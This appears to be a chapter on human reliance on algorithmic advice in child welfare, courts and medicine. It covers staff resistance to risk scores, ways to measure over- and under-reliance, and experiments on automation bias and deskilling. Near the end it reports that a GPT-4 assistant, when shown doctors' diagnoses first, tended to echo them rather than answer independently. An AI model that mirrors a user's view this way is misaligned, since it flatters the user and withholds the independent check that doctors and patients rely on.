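An internal analytics team in Allegheny held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory investigations. Several staff members believed that too many overrides would count against them, and supervisors sometimes ordered an investigation against their own judgment. One said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". A needless visit mostly burdens the family and the caseworker, while the supervisor may be held responsible for an override. By the earlier rule, a supervisor who personally fears a missed child 99 times as much as a needless visit will investigate at a risk of 1 per cent, even if the county's threshold is 10 per cent.

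One Allegheny screener estimated that the office would need at least 50 per cent more caseworkers if it followed only the score. A supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to avoid burdening caseworkers, who had complained to the supervisor about earlier assignments. Caseworkers never see the score, so the supervisor couldn't easily explain those assignments to them. A developer can estimate part of the workload in advance. For example, a county that receives 250 calls a week and flags 13 per cent of them needs enough investigators for about 33 visits a week, plus the visits it makes for other reasons.

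In some offices the score does change decisions. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors saw the score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, little change for the others, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. In Douglas County, by contrast, a team had to reach a consensus before it saw the score. This might explain the different results, but the offices and the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

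### Resistance in police departments and courts

For *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), an ethnographic study, Brayne and Christin spent long periods with staff at work to compare a large urban police department with a midsized criminal court. In both places, staff resented the algorithms because they feared losing their skills and giving managers a new way to watch them. They resisted by foot-dragging, such as delaying or quietly ignoring the tools, and by obscuring the data the tools depended on.

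Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive technologies move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation rather than removing it. For example, if a judge has to explain every departure from a score, the officer who fills in the form could avoid the need for an explanation by choosing milder answers. The court's records would then show the judge always agreeing with the tool. Something similar may have happened in Allegheny, where a worker who believed that the type of allegation affected the score tried not to "go super crazy on allegations" when entering them.

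Eiermann and colleagues saw no open resistance in Douglas County. They suggest that the tool may have been too new to provoke any, or that caseworkers, who often don't stay long in the job, have a weaker position than judges. So a lack of complaints in the first months is not very reassuring.

### How to study a workplace

Interviews take the least effort and show what people believe about their work, but people don't always know what they do. One Allegheny screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. While the researchers watched, the same screener saw a high score and switched from closing a report to investigating it, saying "I have to recommend it". The score was not high enough for the rule to require an investigation.

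Observation also shows where records come from. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* describes a police data operator who typed officers' paper reports into a mapping system. Some reports gave no reason for stopping a person except the note "susp.", for suspicious. After a moment's thought, the operator chose "Theft" from the system's list of offences. A developer who later trained a model on these records would count a theft where the officer had recorded only a suspicion, and could not detect the error from the database.

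Longer studies can show how several tools and rules work together. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest, attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people. They found four algorithms in daily use, for decisions that included trauma care and the risk of sex trafficking. They argue that such tools should take account of a family's strengths as well as its deficits, and that agencies need to adapt their procedures to the tools for caseworkers to benefit. Few agencies will wait eight months for a study, but a short one is much better than none. The Allegheny researchers found most of the problems above in two visits within two weeks.

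Case notes cover far more families than anyone could observe. *Rethinking ”Risk” in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) used software to find recurring themes in caseworkers' notes. It found that the child welfare system was a source of risk to families, because caseworkers watched parents closely and parents had little say in decisions. A score based on the parents' characteristics leaves this out. But the notes give the parents' side only second-hand, because caseworkers wrote them, so a developer still has to talk to parents.

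A trial run in the real workflow is the best way to find practical obstacles. Staff can use a prototype on closed cases during an ordinary shift, with the usual computers and interruptions. Such a trial would probably have exposed the dark-room problem in Thailand and the missing afternoon scores. It can't show how staff behave when their decisions affect a family and a manager is counting how often they override the tool.

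Some organisations won't let outsiders watch. Dutch public bodies became more cautious after scandals over a welfare fraud system and childcare benefits. *Paper vs. practice* therefore combined observation and interviews with court hearings and public documents over four years. This approach is sensible for outside researchers, but a developer whose own client refuses access should probably not build the tool.

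### Five abstraction traps

Computer scientists usually describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out everything else, which they call abstraction. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that this goes wrong when the goal is fairness, because fairness is a property of a court or an agency as a whole. They describe five errors, which they call traps:

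1. The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that produces the outcome. Suppose a bail tool recommends jail for 20 per cent of Black defendants and 20 per cent of white defendants. If a judge follows every such recommendation for Black defendants but only half of those for white defendants, she jails 20 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other. The tool treats the groups equally, but the court doesn't.
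2. The portability trap is to move a tool to a place where its assumptions fail. French engineers once designed light bulbs and generators for West Africa without considering how villagers might share a generator or pay for the electricity. A risk tool can fail in the same way when one court copies it from another.
3. The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the full meaning of a concept such as fairness. Firing a worker because of her race is illegal, but firing the same worker for another reason may be legal. The outcome is identical, so a test that looks only at outcomes can't distinguish the two.
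4. The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a tool changes the organisation around it. Judges sentence people for several reasons, including rehabilitation, retribution and the protection of the public. If a judge has a score for dangerousness and no number for the other aims, dangerousness may come to dominate her sentences.
5. The solutionism trap is to assume that the best solution is technical. If defendants miss court because they can't afford the journey, free bus tickets may help more than a better prediction of who will stay away.

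The list is useful, but it doesn't specify how much of the setting to study. Any tool affects more people and institutions than a developer can study. Selbst and colleagues accept this and suggest including at least one social element alongside the technical ones, such as the judge's reaction to the score. They argue from theory and past cases, and don't test whether projects that avoid the traps do better.

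### Sepsis Watch and Smart Check

Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch seems to have avoided most of these errors. The emergency department has used it since November 2018. Clinicians at Duke had mostly ignored earlier pop-up alerts, so the developers worked with staff to find another way to deliver the warning. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team watches patients' risk levels on a tablet. If a patient's risk is high, the nurse reads the record and calls the emergency doctor, who decides on the treatment.

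Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, found that the tool used at Duke depended on a good deal of unplanned work. Nurses had to learn when to call a busy doctor and how to raise a concern without seeming to give orders to a superior. A hospital that bought only the model would lack part of what made it work at Duke. The study describes how staff made the tool usable but doesn't establish that fewer patients died.

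Amsterdam was at least as careful with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications worth investigating. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025. The city chose a type of model that people could inspect, used 15 characteristics of the applicants and left out nationality. It also asked outside experts for advice and tested the model for bias. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training, and the gap on the test data shrank.

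In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was not clearly better than the caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city ended the project. Careful design had not produced a tool worth using, but the pilot stopped a bad tool before the city relied on it, and a less careful city might never have found out that the tool was bad.

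The two projects differ in more than their design. At Duke, a false alarm leads to a phone call and perhaps some tests, and a correct alarm gets the patient treated sooner. In Amsterdam, a false alarm led to an investigation of someone who had just asked for help. Amsterdam's labels were also worse, because the city had to train its model on its own past investigations, with all the problems of selective labels. Good design can help staff act on a useful prediction, but it can't make up for information missing from the records.

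### Objections from families and communities

Critics of the child protection tools object to more than their accuracy. Washington argues in *Calculated Risks* (2026) that the models use racially stratified data inside a system that surveillance and inequality have already shaped. On this view, a more accurate score would help an agency watch the same families more efficiently.

New York City's child protection agency scores families it is already investigating. According to the news site The Markup, which examined the tool in 2025, the model uses 279 variables to estimate the risk of severe harm to a child, and a high score leads to an extra internal review. Families and their lawyers don't learn about the score. Critics objected to the secrecy and to variables such as the neighbourhood, which can stand in for race and poverty. The agency replied that it uses the score only to help choose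 which cases to review, not to decide whether to remove a child. That addresses the fear that software takes children away, but not the complaint about secrecy, since a review can lead to more scrutiny and families can't contest a score they don't know about.

Oregon's child welfare department stopped using its hotline score in June 2022, weeks after the Associated Press reported on concerns about racial bias in the Allegheny tool that had inspired Oregon's. Officials said the score didn't fit a new screening process, which they said would lead to better and fairer decisions. The withdrawal doesn't show whether the old score was unfair. The department replaced it with Structured Decision Making, the set of forms that Los Angeles also used, so families still face a standard tool, but they can read its questions.

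In New Zealand, officials proposed to score children born in 2015 for their risk of maltreatment and follow them for two years without acting on the scores, to see how accurate the predictions were. The minister for social development, Anne Tolley, stopped the study and wrote on the proposal, "Not on my watch! These are children not lab rats." The case for the study was that nobody should use such scores before checking them, and that the children would have received the same help either way. The silent run of a sepsis model raises a similar problem, but there doctors are already looking after every patient. Knowing for two years that a baby has a very high score and telling nobody is much harder to defend. Officials could have tested the model on older records, where the outcomes had already happened, though those records would have had the usual gaps.

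The best evidence against the charge of racial bias comes from Allegheny. Rittenhouse (2026) used the introduction of the county's tool to study its effects and found that it reduced the gaps between Black and white children in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. An analysis of errors suggested that children in both groups were better off. Baron and colleagues found no evidence in Northampton that the score widened racial disparities. Critics who claim that such tools always make disparities worse have to explain these results.

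But the agencies and their critics are partly answering different questions. Rittenhouse compares decisions made with and without the tool in a county that investigates families either way, while many critics want fewer investigations altogether. If a county already reports and investigates too many Black families, a smaller gap may be a real improvement without resolving the critics' complaint. Parents' views of the agency can also affect whether they seek help. A mother who expects a request for help to count against her may stop asking, and the county then loses both the chance to help and the record her request would have created.

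### What participation can change

People who will use a tool or live with its results can influence whether the agency builds it, what it predicts, what happens after a flag, and how a person can contest a score. The examples mostly involve staff. Allegheny added the type of allegation to its model in 2018 because workers asked for it. Kawakami and colleagues describe workshops on job placement in which data scientists wanted to predict who would stay unemployed, while caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of support. Developers who learn of such a disagreement early can still change the project.

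Families may ask for things that only the child welfare agency can deliver, such as a promise that a request for food won't lead to an investigation. A developer can't guarantee that by removing a variable from the model. Saxena and colleagues cite workshops in which families and child welfare workers expressed distrust of the algorithms. The conclusion was that no technical solution would be fair in itself, and that agencies would also have to change their policies.

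If people's answers can't change anything, the agency is consulting them, not letting them participate. In Amsterdam, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed Smart Check. The city listened but went ahead with the pilot anyway, and the project later ended because of poor results. Allegheny's staff could comment on scores they thought were wrong, but several said the replies only explained why the score was right, and some stopped commenting. An agency can avoid this by writing down, before the first meeting, which decisions are still open and who will answer each objection. It should also show participants the test results, including the bad ones. If no decision is open, it should say so and not call the meeting participation.

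It is less clear whether affected people should have a veto. The case for one seems strongest when a tool mainly burdens a group that has little other power, as Smart Check did. At a child protection hotline, interests conflict, because a parent who wants fewer visits may not speak for a child in danger. Young adults who grew up in foster care can partly represent these children, though some will say the agency came too late and others that it should never have come. Parents with an open case may be afraid to criticise the agency that can take their children, so someone outside the agency should run the meetings and keep participants' names confidential.

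## Recognising and measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an algorithm's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right, so an agency has to find out what the right answer was before it can detect either. If an Allegheny screener sees a high score and decides to investigate a report they had planned to close, someone watching can't tell whether the screener made a mistake or used the tool as the county hoped. It also helps to know what a screener would have done without the score, since people make many mistakes on their own.

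### Errors of commission and omission

Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error, which van Zyl (2026) defines in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite contrary information, and an error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A screener makes an error of commission if she sends an investigator because the score is 19, even though she can see that the software has mixed up two families with the same name. She makes an error of omission if a caller describes a violent new boyfriend and she closes the report because the score is 3.

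Researchers have found both kinds in medicine. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Some patients received heart drugs and blood thinners they didn't need.

The best example of errors of omission is an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, described in Sánchez's (2026) review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, their median sensitivity was 39 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the same cancers without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time.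 The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic. An agency could easily overlook such errors, because a review of flagged cases won't include them.

A user can have good reasons to rely on a tool and still accept a wrong answer. Suppose a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases and a tool in 90, and nothing about a case suggests when the tool is wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time. She will then accept ten wrong answers, and each counts as over-reliance under the usual definition, although any other policy would have led to more mistakes. Her reliance is a fault only if she had information suggesting the tool was wrong, or could have got it with reasonable effort.

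A single outcome doesn't show whether a risk score was wrong, just as it doesn't for AURA's false positives. A manager who picks out the worst outcomes and checks whether staff followed the tool will therefore include some cases of bad luck, and may mistake them for automation bias.

### Why agreement measures neither

Managers can easily count how often staff agree with a tool. Suppose a tool recommends yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 80. Three screeners review the same cases, and each follows the recommendation 80 times.

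| Screener | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Rate of agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100 |
| B | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 80% | 60 |

Screener A catches all the tool's mistakes. Screener B follows right and wrong advice equally often, as if she chose her overrides at random, and would have done better never to override. Screener C accepts all the mistakes and rejects a quarter of the good advice. A monthly report on overrides, like the one Allegheny's staff worried about, would show the same override rate for all three.

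Two separate rates would show the difference. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that the user follows, here 0, 80 and 100 per cent. The under-reliance rate is the share of correct advice that the user rejects, here 0, 20 and 25 per cent. Since this tool is correct four times as often as it is wrong, a screener has four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice, so even a low rate of under-reliance can prevent many correct decisions.

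### First judgment, advice and final decision

The over-reliance rate includes mistakes that the user would have made alone. To separate these out, researchers ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them decide again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject, 20 of which used this method.

| First judgment | Advice | Cases | Correct final decisions |
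|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 |

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use only the cases in which either the user's first judgment or the advice is right, but not both. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the advice is right, and is the share in which the user switches to it. A user who switches in 14 of 20 such cases scores 70 per cent. Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the first judgment is right, and is the share in which the user keeps it. Keeping it in 4 of 10 such cases gives 40 per cent. A user who always follows the advice scores 100 per cent on the first measure and 0 on the second, one who never follows it scores the reverse, and a perfect user would score 100 per cent on both.

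This screener followed wrong advice in 16 of 20 cases, an over-reliance rate of 80 per cent. But in ten of those 16 cases she had already made the same mistake. The advice misled her six times and corrected her 14 times, which raised her correct decisions from 70 to 78.

The total can still hide harm because it counts all mistakes equally. For example, the 14 corrections might each have saved a family a needless visit, while the six new mistakes each left a child in danger. If a county considers leaving a child in danger nine times as bad as a needless visit, it would count 54 units of harm against 14 of benefit.

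When users give a number instead of a yes or no, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate). A screener who estimates the risk at 10 per cent, sees a prediction of 30 per cent and then changes her estimate to 25 per cent has a weight of advice of 0.75. This measures how far the advice moved her but not whether she should have followed it.

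Over-reliance is much easier to measure in a laboratory than at a hotline, where nobody learns the right answer for the calls that screeners close. Asking people for a judgment before they see the advice may also change how they respond to it, since they may want to stick to their first answer. An alternative is to withhold the advice at random and check how often people who never saw it make the same mistake.

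Asking users how much they trust a tool is no substitute for measuring how they decide when it is wrong. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people recruited online diagnosed an invented disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group had more money at stake and was told that the disease was life-threatening. This group made more mistakes when the AI was wrong, but both groups had a median trust score of 3.38.

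### The mammography experiment

The best-known figures on automation bias come from the experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

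Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figure fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists and, even for very experienced ones, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

The researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists working without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes. The gap therefore combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, though reports of the study often treat it all as harm. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60 per cent of cases correctly alone, about 40 of the gap's 60 points would be harm and 20 would be help. The AI system was also fictitious, and its error rate of 30 per cent was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, according to Sánchez. No patient's treatment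 depended on the radiologists' answers. The experiment is good evidence that experts can follow bad advice, but hospitals can't use it to predict how many cancers they will miss.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, does include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a healthy vessel, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. This suggests that experience can protect readers from over-reliance better than the mammography figures imply, though each group contained very few readers.

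Results from real screening programmes are also more favourable. In the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists. The rate of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which might have risen if radiologists had stopped looking where the AI flagged nothing, was no higher with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). The trial tested one AI system in one country's programme, and it didn't measure deaths. Still, a hospital considering a similar system should give this trial much more weight than an experiment with a fictitious system.

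### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give doctors a diagnosis in words, often with reasons. One randomised trial that Sánchez reviews tested what happens when such advice is wrong. In it, 44 doctors assessed six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the other half. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The training didn't fully protect them from the errors. It may have reduced the harm, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained group.

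In another simulated study, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) compared right and wrong AI advice with a baseline among 223 health professionals. They report that correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline. "Tenfold" probably refers to the odds, because a probability can only rise tenfold if it starts at 10% or less.

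The most realistic of these studies, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), used spoken consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 conversations with simulated patients, all with conditions that are hard to diagnose. In 140 conversations, chosen at random, the doctor saw suggestions from an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In the other 120, the assistant still listened and produced suggestions, but the doctor didn't see them.

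This design shows how often doctors make the same mistakes as the assistant when they can't see its suggestion. When the main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57 per cent) where it was visible and 19 of 47 (40 per cent) where it was hidden. A hospital that looked only at consultations with visible suggestions would blame the assistant for many mistakes that doctors would have made anyway. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 37, so the trial doesn't establish that the assistant misled anyone, but it doesn't rule out a large effect.

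The same counts suggest how well the doctors distinguished good advice from bad. When the main suggestion was right, their first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82 per cent) if they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64 per cent) if they couldn't. Seeing the suggestion thus raised agreement with it by about 18 percentage points when it was right and about 16 when it was wrong. The doctors seem to have given the assistant about the same weight in both cases, though with so few consultations this may be chance.

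The assistant nevertheless seems to have helped on balance. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment the right one was among them in 75 per cent of consultations with the assistant and 62 per cent without it. But the doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up, whereas in a real clinic they could. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors with the assistant did slightly worse than those without it. That pattern is uncertain because the researchers judged a case's difficulty by how the unassisted doctors had done on it, so bad luck in that group could make a case look hard and the assistant look useful.

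Both models are old. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but a doctor who rarely sees mistakes may stop looking for them.

### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore algorithms that would have helped them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than the algorithm's. Other experiments have found the opposite, called algorithm appreciation, so people don't dislike algorithms in general. Their willingness to rely on an algorithm probably depends a great deal on what they have seen it do.

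In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and allowed half of them to use GPT-4 alongside the usual reference sources. According to Sánchez, the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent, so the doctors with access to it could have scored far higher by copying its answers.

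The trial didn't measure whether the doctors rejected good advice. Some may have stuck to their first idea after the model contradicted it, which would be under-reliance. Others may have asked it poor questions and never seen the answer that scored 92 per cent. These problems would need different remedies, since better questions won't help a doctor who dismisses the answers. Written cases also favour the model, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. Cusacovich and colleagues cite a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 brought a modest improvement on patient care tasks.

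Under-reliance gets less attention than it should. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 of the 22 experiments reported over-reliance separately, and only 8 reported under-reliance. Yet Grove and Meehl's tally, in which professionals rarely beat a formula, suggests that rejecting good advice may often be the more serious mistake. The Douglas County teams, who found reasons to discount almost any score they disagreed with, might have gained little even from an excellent model.

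### Why users follow wrong advice

Automation bias is more common when people have to decide quickly, according to reviews cited by van Zyl. A screener with a queue of calls, for example, has little time to look for reasons to doubt a score. But more time isn't always enough. In Johnson's experiment, the group with more at stake took longer over each picture and still made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. When little was at stake, people who took longer were much more likely to keep a correct first judgment against wrong advice, with the odds roughly tripling for each standard deviation of extra time. When much was at stake, extra time made almost no difference (an odds ratio of 3.09 × 0.32 ≈ 1). Johnson suspects that people found it hard to verify their own diagnosis and, under pressure, deferred to the AI.

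How hard the output is to check probably matters more. Liu and colleagues cite research in which users deferred more to an algorithm when its output was harder to verify. A radiologist can look again at a spot the software marked. A doctor who receives a diagnosis with an argument for it has to repeat much of the reasoning to find a flaw, and a screener who receives only the number 17 has nothing to check. Sánchez suggests that this difference could explain why AI has helped doctors find cancers and polyps in randomised trials but didn't help them with open-ended diagnosis. The explanation fits the results, though nobody designed those trials to test it.

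Many people also worry that a language model's fluent wording gives readers no warning of mistakes, because the model can state a wrong diagnosis as confidently as a right one. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* collects warnings that come largely from opinion papers and surveys, and Sánchez found no study that tested the idea directly. In one experiment, doctors given the same wrong advice did about equally badly whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. People may simply tend to take advice when they are unsure.

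A user can also follow advice she knows is wrong because she fears being blamed for deviating from it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this as a choice between a safe action and a risky one, which at a hotline would be investigating a report and closing it. Without a recommendation, the screener should apply the earlier threshold of 1/(1 + *k*). If the tool recommends an investigation but she closes the report and the child comes to harm, she also faces a personal penalty, such as an inquiry into her conduct. If that penalty is Δ times as bad as a needless visit, her threshold falls to 1/(1 + *k* + Δ). With *k* = 9 and Δ = 10, it falls from 10 to 5 per cent. If she weighs the score together with what the teacher said about the grandmother and puts the danger at 7 per cent, she will order a visit she believes the family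 doesn't need. The county then loses the benefit of her private information. The distortion can also work in the other direction, when a screener fears criticism for a needless visit that the tool had advised against.

Teaching this screener to recognise the tool's errors won't help, because she has already recognised this one. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest one alternative, which is for the tool to give no recommendation when it is least certain. Their result assumes that people have a disincentive to depart from a recommendation. They don't measure this disincentive, but the Allegheny staff who worried about their overrides described one. To find out whether staff are mistaken or afraid to override the tool, an agency could ask them, in confidence, for their own estimate of the danger as well as their decision.

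Finally, as Selbst and colleagues warned about sentencing, a score can change how much weight people give to risk. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen (2021), in which risk assessments could make people too sensitive to perceived risk and less attentive to other things that mattered to a good decision. Suppose a judge would normally release a defendant who has a 15 per cent chance of missing court, because he would lose his job if jailed. When she sees "15 per cent" on a screen, she gives less weight to the job and jails him. She hasn't accepted a wrong prediction, so none of the measures above would detect a problem. A laboratory experiment can't show how judges behave in court, but a 2023 study by Albright of real bail decisions also found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks.

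### Loss of skill

If users rely on a tool for long enough, their own judgment may get worse, which researchers call deskilling. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible adenomas. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software. According to Sánchez, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the examinations before and 22.4 per cent after, a drop with an interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

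van Zyl calls this the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can weaken unaided performance. Sánchez is more cautious, because nobody assigned patients or periods at random. The patients, the season or some other trend may have changed between the two periods. For example, if doctors started using the software for the patients they considered most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a drop, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts, or whether doctors would recover after a few weeks without the software.

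Even if the drop is real, a clinic that always has the software might still find more adenomas overall. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, similar software raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent, a bigger gain than the loss in Poland, though among different patients. The loss would matter when the software fails, when a doctor moves to a clinic without it, and when the clinic relies on the doctor to notice what the software has missed.

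People who learn their job with a tool may have a different problem, which Liu and colleagues call never-skilling. Their example is a medical student who asks a language model to list the possible causes of sudden breathlessness, and so never learns to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. Such a student has no earlier performance to compare with, so a before-and-after study like the Polish one couldn't detect the loss. The same is true of Allegheny's screeners hired since 2016, who have always had a score. The county could give new and long-serving screeners the same closed reports without scores and compare their answers, though the long-serving screeners would also have more experience.

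## Presenting the algorithm's advice

An agency whose staff follow too much wrong advice can often change how the advice is displayed more easily than it can change the model. It has to choose whether staff see a score, a recommended action or only the facts, and whether they see it before or after forming their own view. It also has to decide whether to add reasons or a measure of uncertainty, and whether to give advice in every case. Designs that make people accept less wrong advice often make them reject more good advice too, so reducing over-reliance isn't enough reason to recommend a design.

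### A score, a recommendation or the facts

In the hotline example, the software could show the hungry boy's score of 17, the words "Recommended: investigate", or only the records it found, with their dates.

A recommendation is quick to read and applies the county's own threshold, so screeners don't each have to set one. But a screener who departs from it may have to defend her decision later, which is one reason people follow advice they believe is wrong. A score leaves her to judge how much risk justifies a visit. Replacing the score with a plain frequency, such as "27 in 100 similar families had a child placed in care within two years", would probably be better than showing both, since the Douglas County teams ignored the placement rates next to the score.

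Showing users only the facts avoids biasing them toward an answer. *Do as AI say*, an experiment in which physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, suggests that a stated diagnosis can make them look for features that fit it. But a screener who gets only the facts has to combine them herself, and Grove and Meehl found that formulas usually do this at least as well as people. Showing only the facts therefore makes most sense when the software is good at finding records and nobody has shown that it is good at weighing them.

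The response options given to users also matter. In Catalonia, officials who use RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, see the rating first and then confirm or change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. This level of agreement doesn't prove over-reliance, but the form doesn't require officials to make their own judgment, and it doesn't show them the 18 per cent figure.

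### Advice before or after the user's judgment

Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments on whether people should see an algorithm's advice before or after making their own judgment. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI that was right about the first two and wrong about the third. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more when people saw it before giving their verdict. This is partly built into the design, since people who gave their verdict first had not yet seen the advice that could mislead them. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen, in which people estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested. People who made their own estimate, saw the algorithm's estimate and then revised theirs did better than those who saw the algorithm's estimate first.

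A trial with doctors gives less support for having people judge before they see the advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its answers with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent with the usual reference sources, and 82 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and revising their own. The 3-point overall difference between the two orders may be due to chance (interval −2 to 8). On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about 9 points higher (interval 1 to 16).

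The results probably differ because the AI was much better than the doctors, averaging 87 per cent on its own, while Agudo and colleagues studied a case where the AI was wrong. Early advice has more influence, which helps if the advice is usually better than the user's own judgment. The case for having users judge before they see the advice is stronger at a hotline, where the model has no record of what the caller has just said. Judging first also gives the agency a record of unaided judgments, which it needs to measure over-reliance.

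Everett and colleagues unexpectedly found that when doctors gave their diagnoses first, the AI's answer, which was meant to be independent, tended to repeat them. In a sample of cases, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time if the doctor had answered first, and 3 per cent if the AI had. A developer can prevent this by having the language model produce its answer before it receives the doctor's, and showing that answer only after the doctor has responded. An ordinary risk score doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use the screener's opinion as an input.

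### Cognitive forcing

Asking for a judgment first is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Hospitals used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose long before they had AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms with a simulated AI. People had to make a first choice before they saw the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

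The 199 participants, whom the researchers recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals. These are the shares of meals for which people picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice with an explanation | Advice with an explanation and forcing |
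|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

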